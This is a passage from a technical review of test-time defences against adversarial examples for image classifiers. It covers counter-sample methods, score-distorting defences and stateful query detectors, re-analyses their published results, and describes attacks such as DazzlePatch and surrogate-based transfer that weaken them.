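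The exceptions seem rare in practice. Across five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the layer changed clean accuracy by at most 0.04 points, though one of two networks for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, lost almost one point. Croce and colleagues also saw occasional label changes, which they attributed to numerical inaccuracy. These changes disappeared when they made the steps smaller.

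### What the added noise changes

Bokobza and Mirsky recognise the same problem in their own method, writing that the gradient steps become ineffective once the attacker crosses the boundary. They add the noise because it can push a weak adversarial example back across. The gradient steps then reinforce whatever label the classifier gives the noisy image, so the full defence should give the same label as the base classifier gives x + z, apart from rare label changes.

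In the two-pixel example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each value gives the score a standard deviation of about 0.32. The attacked image, which scores −0.1, then gets its correct label back about 38% of the time, but the original image, which scores 0.4, gets the wrong label about 10% of the time. If the attacker doubles the budget to 0.25, the attacked image's score falls to −0.6 and the noise restores the correct label only about 3% of the time. So noise helps mainly against attacks that stop as soon as they succeed.

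The published results fit this account. Bokobza and Mirsky compared their defence with SND, an earlier defence that only adds Gaussian noise and is equivalent to theirs with α = 0. Both had a clean accuracy of 74.3% on ImageNet and 91.2% on CIFAR-10. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the two systems label every image alike, but decision-based attacks, which use only the label, also failed at similar rates. On CIFAR-10, the failure rates of three such attacks were 0.873, 0.484 and 0.653 against SND and 0.848, 0.485 and 0.662 against the full defence. The gradient steps made a large difference only against attacks that use the scores.

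So against a white-box attacker, the full defence can be expected to do about as well as noise alone. Noise alone gave no useful protection when Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, added Gaussian noise to the input of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Robust accuracy, measured as the worst result on each image over nine attacks, went from 56.12% to 56.14%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.36% to 84.93%. A different noise level or base classifier could give a different figure.

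### The SimBA theorem

Alfarra and colleagues support their layer with a theorem about SimBA, a score-based query attack. In the version they analyse, SimBA picks one pixel value at random, tries raising and lowering it by η, and keeps the change that increases the loss most. They first calculate how many steps are enough to bring the expected size of the gradient below a chosen level ρ, at which point the loss has nearly stopped rising.

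They then let the layer take a step of its own, on the same pixel value but in the opposite direction, with size (1 − c)η. The two steps partly cancel, leaving a net step of cη. If c is zero or negative, nothing is left of the attacker's step and SimBA never succeeds. If c is between 0 and 1, the calculated number of steps grows by the factor

G(c) = (ρ/n − Mη/2) / ((ρ/n − cMη/2) · c),

where n is the number of pixel values and M limits how fast the gradient can change from one image to a nearby one. This factor is always greater than 1. When the layer's step is half the attacker's, c is 0.5 and the factor lies between 1.33 and 2, depending on η.

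The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The gradient changes no faster than M allows, and the attacker's steps are smaller than ρ/(nM).
- If moving a pixel value one way raises the loss, moving it the other way lowers it. This condition, called local monotonicity, appears only in the appendix.
- The base classifier labels the incoming image correctly. This too appears only in the appendix.
- The layer takes a single step, along the pixel value that SimBA has just picked at random.

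The real layer does not fit the last assumption, because it takes two gradient steps on all the pixel values at once and has no access to the attacker's random choice. More seriously, the proof adds the layer's change to the image that the attacker carries forward to the next step. In a real attack, the attacker keeps their own copy of the image, and the layer starts again from whatever they submit. In the two-pixel example, each SimBA step lowers the score by the same amount with or without the layer. An attacker who gets exact scores would cross the boundary on the same query in both cases.

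The factor G also compares two numbers of steps that are each sufficient but may not be necessary, so a larger number for the defended network does not show that attacking it takes longer.

The appendix extends the theorem to a white-box attacker who follows the gradient. Again, the attack never succeeds if the layer's steps are at least as large as the attacker's. But the attacker can avoid the layer by computing the adversarial image on the base classifier alone, as Alfarra and colleagues point out. The theorem is therefore poor evidence of robustness, even though the layer hinders many score-based attacks in practice.

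### White-box results on CIFAR-10

The main white-box experiment added the layer to five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and ran AutoAttack with ε = 8/255. Measured robust accuracy rose by about 19 percentage points on average. The strongest of the five used adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a variant of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights. Its robust accuracy rose from 60.5% to 79.2%. On CIFAR-100, two networks gained 10 to 12 points.

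Of the nine defences that Croce and colleagues re-tested, this layer was the one that only matched its base classifier's robustness. On an AWP network, it added no robustness against either RayS or an APGD attack transferred from the base classifier.

| Robust accuracy of an AWP network on CIFAR-10 | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy loss (Alfarra and colleagues) | 63.8% | 80.7% |
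| APGD, DLR loss (Alfarra and colleagues) | 60.5% | 81.5% |
| FAB (Alfarra and colleagues) | 61.0% | 87.1% |
| All of AutoAttack (Alfarra and colleagues) | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| APGD, transferred from the base (Croce and colleagues) | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| RayS (Croce and colleagues) | 66.6% | 66.6% |

The 66.6% accuracy comes from a fairly weak attack. AutoAttack reduced the base classifier's accuracy to 60.5%, and if the defended system keeps the base classifier's labels, the same images would reduce its accuracy to 60.5% too.

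The FAB result was already a warning sign. The layer hardly moves the boundary that FAB searches for, yet with the layer in place FAB found almost none of the adversarial examples it had found without it. Accuracy under FAB was 87.1% with the layer, against a clean accuracy of 88.3%.

Croce and colleagues attribute such failures to overconfidence. That can't be the whole explanation, because the DLR loss, which overconfidence cannot flatten, did no better. The layer's large steps are another likely cause. The attack computes its gradient at the counter-sample, which may be 77 levels away from the incoming image, and in a deep network a gradient taken that far away can point in an unhelpful direction.

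With one step (K = 1) instead of two, the AWP network scored 74.5% under AutoAttack, and its score kept rising as Alfarra and colleagues increased K to 5. They took this as evidence that a stronger layer gives more robustness. But the number of steps can't affect the true robust accuracy if the labels stay the same, so the rising scores more likely mean that AutoAttack was missing more and more adversarial examples.

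Alfarra and colleagues also tried two decision-based attacks on 100 images. Under the Boundary Attack, robust accuracy was 86% both with and without the layer. Under QEBA, it was 85% without the layer and 86% with it. They describe this difference of one image as a notable improvement. Croce and colleagues suspect that the Boundary Attack was set up incorrectly or stopped too early, since 86% is close to the clean accuracy of 88%. AutoAttack had found adversarial examples for far more of the images.

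Kulkarni and Weng later re-tested the layer on three other adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Three of their nine attacks ran on the defended system, and the other six transferred images from the base classifier. Worst-case robust accuracy fell by 0.01 percentage points on two networks (from 51.01% to 51.00% and from 56.12% to 56.11%) and stayed at 52.45% on the other. The layer made each classification take about eight times as long.

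They found a similar weakness in their own defence, which uses the predicted label to decide which of the network's internal units to switch off. When they predicted the label from the image without added noise, the defence appeared to add two to three points under AutoAttack, but under the worst case of the nine attacks it scored 56.12%, the same as the base classifier. When they predicted the label from a noisy copy instead, it gained 1.3 to 1.8 points. Unlike a reinforcing counter-sample, their defence can change the label in its second pass, so this gain doesn't apply to the two algorithms here.

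### The case for ignoring white-box attackers

Alfarra and colleagues do not claim that the layer survives an attacker who knows everything. They call that the least realistic setting and say that worst-case results "may be uninteresting for real deployments". Commercial image-recognition services usually return predictions without revealing the model, so most attackers can only send queries. If two classifiers are equally robust in the worst case, it makes sense to prefer the one harder to attack with queries, especially when the improvement needs no retraining and barely affects clean accuracy.

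This is a reasonable argument for a limited use of the layer, but it holds only for attackers who depend on the returned scores. Restricting attackers to queries is not enough, because RayS needs neither weights nor scores, and the layer did nothing to stop it.

The weights may not be secret either. Both papers ran their ImageNet tests on a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with weights that anyone can download. If a company put either defence in front of such a network, an attacker could run the same model, and the noise added by the defence would be the only part they couldn't predict.

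Bokobza and Mirsky limit their claim to query attacks and assume that the first image in an attack is not yet adversarial. That assumption can fail in a transfer attack, where the first query may already be adversarial. Their tests of adaptive attackers cover repeated queries and larger attack steps, but not images prepared on a copy of the base classifier.

### White-box tests on ImageNet

No one appears to have tested either algorithm in its original form against white-box attacks on ImageNet. Alfarra and colleagues ran only two score-based query attacks there, and Bokobza and Mirsky ran only query attacks. Kulkarni and Weng tested their own defence on ImageNet but left out the anti-adversary layer.

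The Square attack succeeded every time against Bokobza and Mirsky's undefended ResNet-50, so an attacker with the weights could run it on a private copy and submit the resulting images to the defended model. If the defended model gives them the same labels as the undefended copy, the anti-adversary layer's robust accuracy would be zero. The noisy version would do about as well as noise alone. That is probably close to zero too, because an attacker with gradients can push an image far past the decision boundary.

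The closest published test used CLIP, a model trained on images and captions that classifies an image by finding the best-matching class name. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) adapted the anti-adversary layer to CLIP as a comparison for their own method. They ran the layer for two steps with a limit of 4/255. The attacker had CLIP's weights but did not know about the layer, so the attack was ten steps of PGD on the undefended model.

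On ImageNet with ε = 1/255, the layer raised robust accuracy from 1.15% to 8.67% and lowered clean accuracy from 59.69% to 54.27%. Random noise of the same strength raised robust accuracy to only 1.77%, so the gain came mostly from the layer's optimisation. These changes in accuracy mean that the adapted layer must change some labels, probably because it raises the image's similarity to the best-matching class name without lowering its similarity to the others, so another name can become the best match.

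A robust accuracy of 8.67% is still very low for an attack that can change each pixel value by only one level, and an attack that took the layer into account might reduce it further. With ε = 4/255, average robust accuracy over 16 datasets was 0.53% with the layer and 0.09% without it.

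## Counter-samples against attackers who can only query

Reinforcing counter-samples leave nearly all of the base classifier's adversarial examples in place, so they can help only by making those examples harder to find. They do this best against score-based attacks, which use small changes in the returned scores to guide their search. In Bokobza and Mirsky's ImageNet results, they help greatly against these attacks, but barely more than random noise does against attacks that see only the label.

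### How an attacker steers by scores

The attacker needs a measure of how close an image is to changing its label. The usual choice is the margin J, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The attack succeeds once J falls below zero. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) describes two ways to lower J without access to the gradient.

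One is to estimate the gradient. The attacker picks a random direction u, submits the image x and a slightly changed copy x + μu, and computes

g = ( J(x + μu) − J(x) ) / μ · u.

If μ is 0.01 and the margin drops from 0.400 to 0.397, the slope along u is −0.3, so moving along u helps the attack. The attacker averages many such estimates and takes a step in the direction opposite to the average. NES and Bandit both work this way. Bandit saves queries by assuming that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients and that the gradient changes little from one step to the next.

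The other method is random search. The attacker submits x + μu, keeps it if the margin falls, and otherwise tries another direction. Square and SimBA both work this way.

Both methods compare two nearly equal answers, so a little noise can spoil the comparison. In the two-pixel example, where the score is 3x₁ − x₂, lowering the first value by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.03. If the defender adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each value, the attacker sees a drop only 75% of the time. A change of 0.05 would show up almost every time. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) also found through theoretical analysis that the protection depends on the size of the defender's noise relative to the attacker's changes. The attacker can also submit each image ten times and average the answers, which in this example raises the 75%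 to 98%.

### What the gradient steps add to the noise

A counter-sample defence adds noise and then moves the image towards its predicted class. This greatly shrinks the differences the attacker looks for. In the two-pixel example, ten steps with α = 0.1 reduce the effect of a small image change on the returned probability to about a fifteenth of what it was. But the difference keeps its sign, and the effect of the noise shrinks by the same factor, because the defender adds the noise before taking the steps. With a linear classifier and exact scores, the attacker is no worse off than with noise alone.

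The steps can mislead the attacker only because a deep network isn't linear. The attacker asks about x and gets an answer about a different image, where raising the same pixel value may have the opposite effect. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.60 for one candidate image and 0.55 for another. The attacker should keep the second, but if the defender's steps raise these probabilities to 0.93 and 0.95, the attacker keeps the first.

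Such mistakes don't have to happen every time. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) relates their frequency to the angle between the true gradient and the one the returned scores imply. For small random changes, the share of wrong decisions is roughly the angle divided by 180°. At 50° the attacker is wrong 28% of the time and still makes slow progress, while at 90° the search is no better than guessing.

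### The ImageNet test

Bokobza and Mirsky tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with ε = 0.05, ten attacks and up to 10,000 queries per image. In the journal version, the attacks failed 74.7% of the time on average, compared with 13% without a defence. The 2024 preprint reports nearly the same average, 75.1%, and gives the rate for each attack. It also includes two defences that only add noise: RND, from Qin and colleagues, and SND, from *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021).

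| Attack failure rate on ImageNet | No defence | SND | RND | Counter-samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 7.0% | 7.5% | 11.0% | 65.8% |
| ZO-signSGD | 12.5% | 69.1% | 53.5% | 85.1% |
| Bandit | 1.0% | 53.1% | 49.3% | 59.4% |
| SignHunter | 0% | 39.0% | 44.7% | 76.1% |
| ECO | 0% | 38.3% | 57.7% | 80.0% |
| SimBA | 23.7% | 87.0% | 79.7% | 87.3% |
| Square | 0% | 13.1% | 24.1% | 51.9% |
| **Average, score-based** | 6.3% | 43.9% | 45.7% | 72.2% |
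| SignOPT | 16.2% | 95.2% | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| HopSkipJump | 60.0% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 79.4% |
| GeoDA | 11.2% | 68.0% | 66.7% | 69.6% |
| **Average, label only** | 29.1% | 79.6% | 79.3% | 81.7% |
| **Average, all ten** | 13.2% | 54.6% | 55.8% | 75.1% |

Noise alone raises the average from 13% to about 55%, roughly two thirds of the total improvement. The gradient steps add another 20 points, nearly all against score-based attacks. Against the three label-only attacks, ten gradient steps add about two points, while one step adds nothing and leaves the average at 79.3%, the same as for noise alone. We would expect this if the steps almost never change a label.

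Bokobza and Mirsky say that they used 1,000 ImageNet images, but some of the attacks may have run on only about 100, of which the network had classified 79 correctly. Six of the ten counter-sample rates match fractions of 79 after rounding (0.658 is 52/79, 0.873 is 69/79 and 0.962 is 76/79), and chance would produce only about one match in ten. With a sample that small, the margin of error on a single rate would be about ten points either way, instead of three or four. The preprint also gives two different rates for SND against ZO-signSGD, 69.1% and 25.3%, for what seems to be the same test. The gains against NES and SignHunter are too large for this to matter, but a difference of two points is within the margin of error at either sample size.

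Bokobza and Mirsky also tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Attacks on it failed 66.9% of the time on average, and it did better than counter-samples against four of the ten attacks, including HopSkipJump (92.6%) and SimBA (94.9%). But it classified fewer than half of the clean images correctly. When the failure rates are multiplied by clean accuracy, counter-samples score higher on all ten attacks.

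### The anti-adversary layer on ImageNet

Alfarra and colleagues ran their two score-based attacks on 500 ImageNet images. They report accuracy under attack instead of the failure rate. Clean accuracy was 79.2% in all three cases.

| Accuracy under attack on ImageNet | No defence | SND | Anti-adversary layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, 5,000 queries | 22.4% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| NES, 10,000 queries | 21.0% | 60.2% | 66.0% |
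| Bandit, 5,000 queries | 65.2% | 72.8% | 73.6% |
| Bandit, 10,000 queries | 58.2% | 73.2% | 74.4% |

Noise alone again gives most of the improvement. At 10,000 queries, the layer's advantage over noise is 5.8 points (29 images) against NES and 1.2 points (6 images) against Bandit. With either defence, accuracy under Bandit was slightly higher when the attacker had more queries. Extra queries can't protect the classifier, so these results must vary by at least a few images from run to run, and the 1.2-point advantage could be chance.

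These attacks were also surprisingly weak. Bandit failed on 73% of the images that the undefended network had classified correctly, compared with 1% in Bokobza and Mirsky's test and 0.4% in one by Dashtbani and colleagues. NES failed against SND 76% of the time here, compared with 7.5% in Bokobza and Mirsky's test. The layer's ImageNet figures are therefore weak evidence of how it would fare against a well-run attack.

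No independent group appears to have re-tested either algorithm against query attacks on ImageNet. Dashtbani and colleagues, Javeri and colleagues, and Fu, Guo and Luo (in *Dashed Line Defense*) all compared defences against such attacks on ImageNet in 2026, but none included counter-samples or the anti-adversary layer.

### Two attacks adapted to counter-samples

Bokobza and Mirsky tried two ways of adapting the attacks to their defence. In the first, the attacker submits every image M times and averages the answers to cancel the noise. They allowed 10,000 × M queries, so that averaging did not shorten the attack.

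| Average failure rate, seven score-based attacks on ImageNet | M = 1 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SND | 37.7% | 22.7% |
| RND | 47.1% | 24.4% |
| Counter-samples | 72.2% | 76.1% |

Averaging removes about half of the protection that noise gives and none of the protection that counter-samples give. This is good evidence that the gradient steps mislead these attacks even without noise. Averaging counters only the noise, and most of the protection against NES comes from the gradient steps. The result is weaker evidence that the defence can withstand an adapted attack. The failure rate of NES rose from 65.8% to 91.0% when the attacker had ten times as many queries, but a well-designed attack would not get worse, because it could ignore the extra answers.

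The second adaptation uses larger attack steps, to cross the decision boundary before the defender's steps can pull the image back.

| Failure rate against counter-samples | Normal step | 2 × step | 10 × step |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, ImageNet | 65.8% | 38.3% | 75.9% |
| ZO-signSGD, ImageNet | 85.1% | 77.2% | 78.4% |
| Bandit, ImageNet | 59.4% | 55.0% | 57.0% |
| SimBA, ImageNet | 87.3% | 86.0% | 89.0% |
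| NES, CIFAR-10 | 76.4% | 46.5% | 20.4% |

Doubling the normal step raised the success rate of NES on ImageNet from 34% to 62%. With clean accuracy at 74.3%, accuracy under attack is at most 0.743 × 0.383, or 28.5%, well below the 38.6% limit from the Square attack. Bokobza and Mirsky conclude that the defence remains robust on ImageNet because the attack's failure rate is high again at ten times the normal step. But an attacker would choose the step that works best, which might be three or four times the normal size.

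On CIFAR-10, steps ten times as large removed counter-samples' advantage over noise. NES failed on 20.4% of images with counter-samples, 20.2% with RND and 21.5% with SND. On ImageNet, counter-samples clearly outperformed noise against NES at every step size.

In their journal abstract, Bokobza and Mirsky also claim better robustness to adaptive attacks than other defences, but they give no separate figures for adaptive attacks there. Neither adaptation in the preprint changes how the attacker searches. An attacker could, for instance, sometimes accept an image that seems worse to escape a misleading region. Fu and colleagues tried this against other defences.

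### Attacks that use a surrogate model

All ten attacks learn only from their queries. Real attackers can also prepare images on their own surrogate network, or combine the surrogate with queries, but Bokobza and Mirsky did not test either approach.

Surrogates work well against ordinary ImageNet networks. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested the LGV attack, which makes images on surrogates without querying the target, and it fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 90% of the time. TREMBA and BASES, which combine surrogates with queries, succeeded 90% and 81% of the time. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, all three attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time. A counter-sample defence should do about as badly as the ordinary network, or slightly better because of its noise.

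An attacker can build a good surrogate without the target's weights. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) describes an attack that submits images to the defended system, trains a new network on the labels it returns, and then runs a white-box attack on that network. The paper tests this and related attacks on nine defences, using CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Seven of the nine improved on an undefended network by less than 25 percentage points. The nine did not include counter-samples, but this attack never has to follow the misleading scores.

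A surrogate also makes label-only attacks faster. *Hard Label Based Small Query Black Box Adversarial Attack* (Park, 2024) used one to guide such an attack and got about five times the success rate of earlier methods with only 100 or 250 queries. An attacker could use the same approach against a defence that distorts the scores, because the guidance comes from the surrogate.

### Would returning only labels work as well?

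Score-based attacks cannot run against a service that returns only labels. An attacker who gets scores can always ignore them. So if the gradient steps leave the labels unchanged, a service that adds the same noise and returns only labels must be at least as hard to attack as a counter-sample defence that returns scores. The label-only service also avoids computing the steps.

The ImageNet results show the same pattern. On average, label-only attacks failed 79.6% of the time against SND, and score-based attacks failed 72.2% of the time against counter-samples. The strongest attack against SND was GeoDA, which failed 68.0% of the time, and the strongest against counter-samples was Square, which failed 51.9% of the time. Hiding the scores without adding noise was much less effective, with GeoDA failing only 11.2% of the time.

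These figures probably overstate how well noise protects. The three label-only attacks assume that the same image always gets the same label, but a noisy system can give different labels to an image near the decision boundary. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts HopSkipJump to noisy answers by estimating how likely each label is near the boundary. Against this version, several published randomised defences offered almost no more protection than their base classifiers. HopSkipJump is also a poor test at this budget, because it failed on 60% of ImageNet images even with no defence. RayS would have been a better choice, and newer label-only attacks are stronger. For example, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports a success rate over six points higher than a RayS variant's on an adversarially trained ImageNet network.

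Counter-samples therefore make the most sense for a service that has to return scores, perhaps because its customers use them to decide which predictions a person should check. But the defence makes those scores less useful. In the two-pixel example, ten gradient steps raise the probability of class A from 0.60 to 0.91. Clean accuracy does not reveal this, because the label is still correct.

### Altering the scores directly

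A defender can try to mislead score-based attacks by changing the scores instead of the image. Dashtbani and colleagues propose Random Logit Scaling (RLS), which multiplies all the class scores by a new random number for every query, before the network converts them into probabilities. The order of the classes stays the same, so clean accuracy does not change. RLS adds one multiplication per score, while counter-samples need several passes through the network.

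Dashtbani and colleagues used the same base classifier, perturbation budget and query limit as Bokobza and Mirsky, so the results are roughly comparable. Their measurements of how well noise works are also close, except against ZO-signSGD. This agreement gives some support to Bokobza and Mirsky's baseline.

| Attack failure rate on ImageNet | Noise (Bokobza and Mirsky) | Noise (Dashtbani and colleagues) | RLS | Counter-samples |
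|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 11.0% | 16.3% | 43.1% | 65.8% |
| ZO-signSGD | 53.5% | 32.4% | 51.5% | 85.1% |
| Bandit | 49.3% | 46.7% | 72.5% | 59.4% |
| SignHunter | 44.7% | 47.8% | 78.6% | 76.1% |
| Square | 24.1% | 24.6% | 51.5% | 51.9% |

The RLS figures are for multipliers between 0.5 and 1,000. RLS averages 59% on these five attacks, and counter-samples average 68%. Counter-samples also do better in the worst case. Square, the most effective attack on them, failed 51.9% of the time, while NES, the most effective attack on RLS, failed 43.1%.

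Dashtbani and colleagues tested RLS against an attacker who averages repeated answers. On CIFAR-10, ten repeats raised the success rate of the Square attack only from 36% to 43%. RLS may be easier to defeat than this result suggests, because averaging is not the best approach to a random multiplier. A multiplier has no effect on AutoAttack's DLR loss, so an attacker who receives the scaled scores could use that loss and should see the same values as without the defence.

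Another approach reverses the attacker's sense of direction. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a defence from 2022, changes the scores so that the margin appears to rise when it is really falling. In its simplest version, the attacker sees

D(J) = 2⌊J/τ⌋τ + τ − J,

where ⌊J/τ⌋ is J/τ rounded down and τ is a fixed interval length. With τ = 6, a true margin of 10 appears as 8, and a true margin of 8 appears as 10. An attacker who improves the image from 10 to 8 therefore thinks it has got worse.

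An obvious response for the attacker is to search in the opposite direction. Fu and colleagues altered the Square attack to switch between lowering and raising the apparent margin whenever it stops making progress. They ran it on 1,000 ImageNet images that the network WideResNet-50 had classified correctly, with 2,500 queries each. Accuracy under attack fell from 73.4% to 22.2% with the simple version of AAA, and from 52.4% to 36.8% with a second version that replaces the straight lines with a sine-like curve. Dashtbani and colleagues found much the same attack, and on CIFAR-10 it raised the success rate against the sine version from 46% to 81%.

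Fu and colleagues propose a replacement, Dashed Line Defense, which shows some margins on a rising line and others on a falling one so that an attacker cannot rely on either direction. It kept 60.9% accuracy under the best of the four search methods they tried, compared with about 53% for noise. None of those methods involves undoing the formula, which anyone who knows its two settings can easily do. With their settings, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, a true margin of 8 appears as either 9.2 or 7.2. Within the interval from 6 to 12, the rising line gives only values above 7.8 and the falling line only values below it. The attacker can therefore tell which line applies and recover the 8 from either answer: 6 + (9.2 − 7.8)/0.7 = 8, and 6 + (7.8 − 7.2)/0.3 = 8.

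Counter-samples do not have this weakness. The returned scores depend on the network's gradients around the submitted image, so an attacker can't undo the change without a copy of the network. Javeri and colleagues also use the network's gradients, but to find replacement probabilities that keep the top label but imply a gradient pointing away from the true one. On ten ImageNet images, the implied and true gradients differed in direction by 24.5° to 84.4°. On 1,000 ImageNet images with a vision transformer, the more effective of two adapted attacks succeeded 30.1% of the time against their method, compared with 36.2% against RLS and 40.5% against AAA. The method distorts the scores about twice as much as AAA, and like every defence that changes only the scores, it doesn't protect against label-only attacks.

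### Detecting a series of suspicious queries

Query attacks submit hundreds or thousands of almost identical images, which few ordinary users would do. A stateful defence stores past queries and flags any new query that is too similar to them. Bokobza and Mirsky object that this is hard to run on a large service and assumes the attacker uses a single account. Their own defence treats each image separately and stores nothing.

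The first stateful detector compared queries only within an account, so an attacker could avoid it by using several accounts, as *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out. Blacklight, a later system, computes short fingerprints of overlapping parts of each image and compares them with a database covering all users. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng and Hooda (2023) got around such systems with an attack called OARS, which first uses queries to learn what the detector flags and then chooses changes that stay below its threshold. OARS raised success rates against the stateful defences of the time from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets.

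Newer detectors try to catch OARS too. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) links similar queries into a graph and looks for suspicious patterns in the whole graph, because comparing single pairs of images misses careful attackers and flags innocent users. AdvQDet uses a version of CLIP's image encoder trained to give an image and its altered copies similar representations. GWAD looks at how each query differs from the one before. Each detector's designers reported that OARS never succeeded against it.

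In 2026, Ali, Azad and colleagues re-tested the three defences in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* and broke or weakened all of them. The ordinary Square attack beat GWAD more than 99% of the time on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.05. A version of Square that changes 150 squares at once beat Query Provenance Analysis on 59.5% of 200 ImageNet images, and on 67.5% after four restarts with new random numbers.

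AdvQDet needed a new attack, DazzlePatch, which works as follows:

1. Cut out the central part of the target image, 160 of its 224 pixels across, and place it inside the border of an unrelated photograph.
2. Submit the combined image and use the returned scores to improve the central part. Use a different photograph for the border each time, so that the queries look unalike.
3. Once the label changes, continue until the classifier is confident in the wrong class.
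4. Put the original border back. The final image is then within the budget, and the extra confidence helps it stay misclassified.

With ε = 0.05, DazzlePatch succeeded against AdvQDet on 21% of images at the first attempt and 39% after nine restarts. Restarts are realistic because a detector can't store every query forever, so an attacker can wait until it deletes the old ones. With ε = 0.09 and 21 restarts, the attack succeeded on 75.5% of images.

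AdvQDet also flags innocent images when the classes look alike. On a set of German traffic signs, it flagged 99.5% of pictures of one speed limit sign as attacks on pictures of other classes, and 72.6% with a stricter threshold. For a flagged image, AdvQDet returns the label of the stored image it most resembles, so users who submitted these pictures would get the wrong label.

Ali and colleagues then combined AdvQDet with random cropping and resizing of each incoming image. This lowered DazzlePatch's success rate from 39% to 21.5% at ε = 0.05 with nine restarts, and from 75.5% to 49% at ε = 0.09 with 21 restarts. Counter-samples might work well in place of the cropping and resizing, because DazzlePatch relies on the returned scores to improve the central part of the image. However, nobody appears to have combined counter-samples with a stateful detector.

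## Counter-samples that try to correct a wrong prediction

A reinforcing counter-sample can't undo a successful attack, because it strengthens whatever label the attacker has produced. A revising counter-sample is meant to change that label back. This is plausible because, if the attacker changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels, the original photograph is within 8 levels of the attacked one. If the classifier was right about the original, a defender who searches within that distance has at least one correctly labelled image to find. Recognising it is hard, because the defender doesn't know the correct label or even whether there was an attack.

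The simplest approach is to push every image away from its current label. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, using 8,492 CIFAR-10 images that an adversarially trained network classified correctly. PGD fooled the network on 2,908 of them. A second attack, which pushed these images away from their wrong labels, changed 2,889 of the labels, 1,928 of them back to the correct class. The second attack also changed the labels of 2,551 of the 5,584 images that had withstood PGD. Wrong labels were thus much easier to change than correct ones (99% against 46%), but applying the second attack to every image would correct 1,928 predictions and make 2,551 correct ones wrong.

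A useful objective has to affect wrongly labelled images more selectively. Wu and colleagues proposed one, which they call the hedge defence. Others appear in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (Mao, Chiquier and colleagues, 2021), *AID-Purifier* (Hwang, Lee and Rhee, 2021) and *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning* (Shi, Holtz and Mishne, 2021).

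| Settings on CIFAR-10 | What the steps do | Steps | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge defence | Raise the summed loss of all classes | 20 | 8/255 |
| Mao and colleagues | Make altered copies of the image look alike to a second network | 40 | 16/255 |
| AID-Purifier | Lower a detector's estimate that someone attacked the image | 10 | 8/255 |
| Shi and colleagues | Make the scores agree for the image and a flipped copy | 5, for each of 11 limits | The limit that works best |

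### The hedge defence

The defence adds random noise to the incoming image and then takes signed steps that increase

H(x) = L(x, 1) + L(x, 2) + … + L(x, K),

where L(x, c) is the cross-entropy loss for class c and K is the number of classes. Wu and colleagues reason that adversarial training flattens the loss around the correct class, which makes that class harder to attack than the others. If the defender attacks all the classes at once, the wrong ones should give way first.

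The gradient of H doesn't support this explanation. With class scores z, the loss for class c is −z_c + log Σ exp(zⱼ), so

H = K log Σ exp(zⱼ) − Σ zⱼ, and ∂H/∂zⱼ = K·pⱼ − 1,

where pⱼ is the probability of class j. The steps therefore push up every class with a probability above 1/K and push down the rest, and the most probable class gets the strongest push upwards.

Suppose a network with ten classes gives an attacked picture of a dog a probability of 0.5 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.025 for each of the other eight classes. The pushes are +4 for cat, +2 for dog and −0.75 for each of the others, so the objective favours the wrong label. If the image gradients of the class scores point in unrelated directions, dog gains on cat only if its squared gradient is more than twice cat's. This is nearly the opposite of the explanation, in which the right class is the one that hardly responds. In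 a real network the gradients overlap, and pushing the unlikely classes down may help dog more than cat, but the objective does not ensure this.

With two classes, the pushes are 2p − 1 and 1 − 2p, so a small step always strengthens the current label. This is awkward for Wu and colleagues, whose theoretical example has two classes. There they move the input against the sum of the two score gradients, which accounts for the −Σ zⱼ part of H but leaves out the logarithm.

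In a numerical version of their example, the input is a single value x, the true boundary is at 0, the learned boundary is at 0.5, and the score difference is 10(x − 0.5). An attacker moves a positive example from 1.2 to 0.2, and the classifier labels it negative. By Wu and colleagues' calculation, a defence with a budget of 1 moves it back to 1.2. But at 0.2 the classifier gives the positive class a probability of only 0.05, so steps that increase H move it the other way, to −0.8.

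Wu and colleagues have some evidence for their account. On CIFAR-10 images whose predictions the defence corrected, the right class was generally less sensitive to small changes than the wrong one, and the pattern reversed on images whose predictions it made wrong. This association does not explain why the steps would favour the less sensitive class.

Their second explanation fits the algebra better. H equals K times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between a uniform prediction and the network's own, plus a constant, so increasing H makes the prediction more confident. Adversarial examples often get low-confidence predictions, and the nearest confident prediction may be the original label.

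This would explain why the defence works best against attacks that stop just past the decision boundary. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network called TRADES, it raised accuracy by 20.8 points under FAB and 15.3 under Square, but only 3.2 under PGD. Random noise alone gave 15.8 of the 20.8 points under FAB. On a network without adversarial training, the defence left accuracy under PGD at 0%. An attacker who knows about the defence can also aim for a decisive wrong prediction from the start.

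### Using structure in the image

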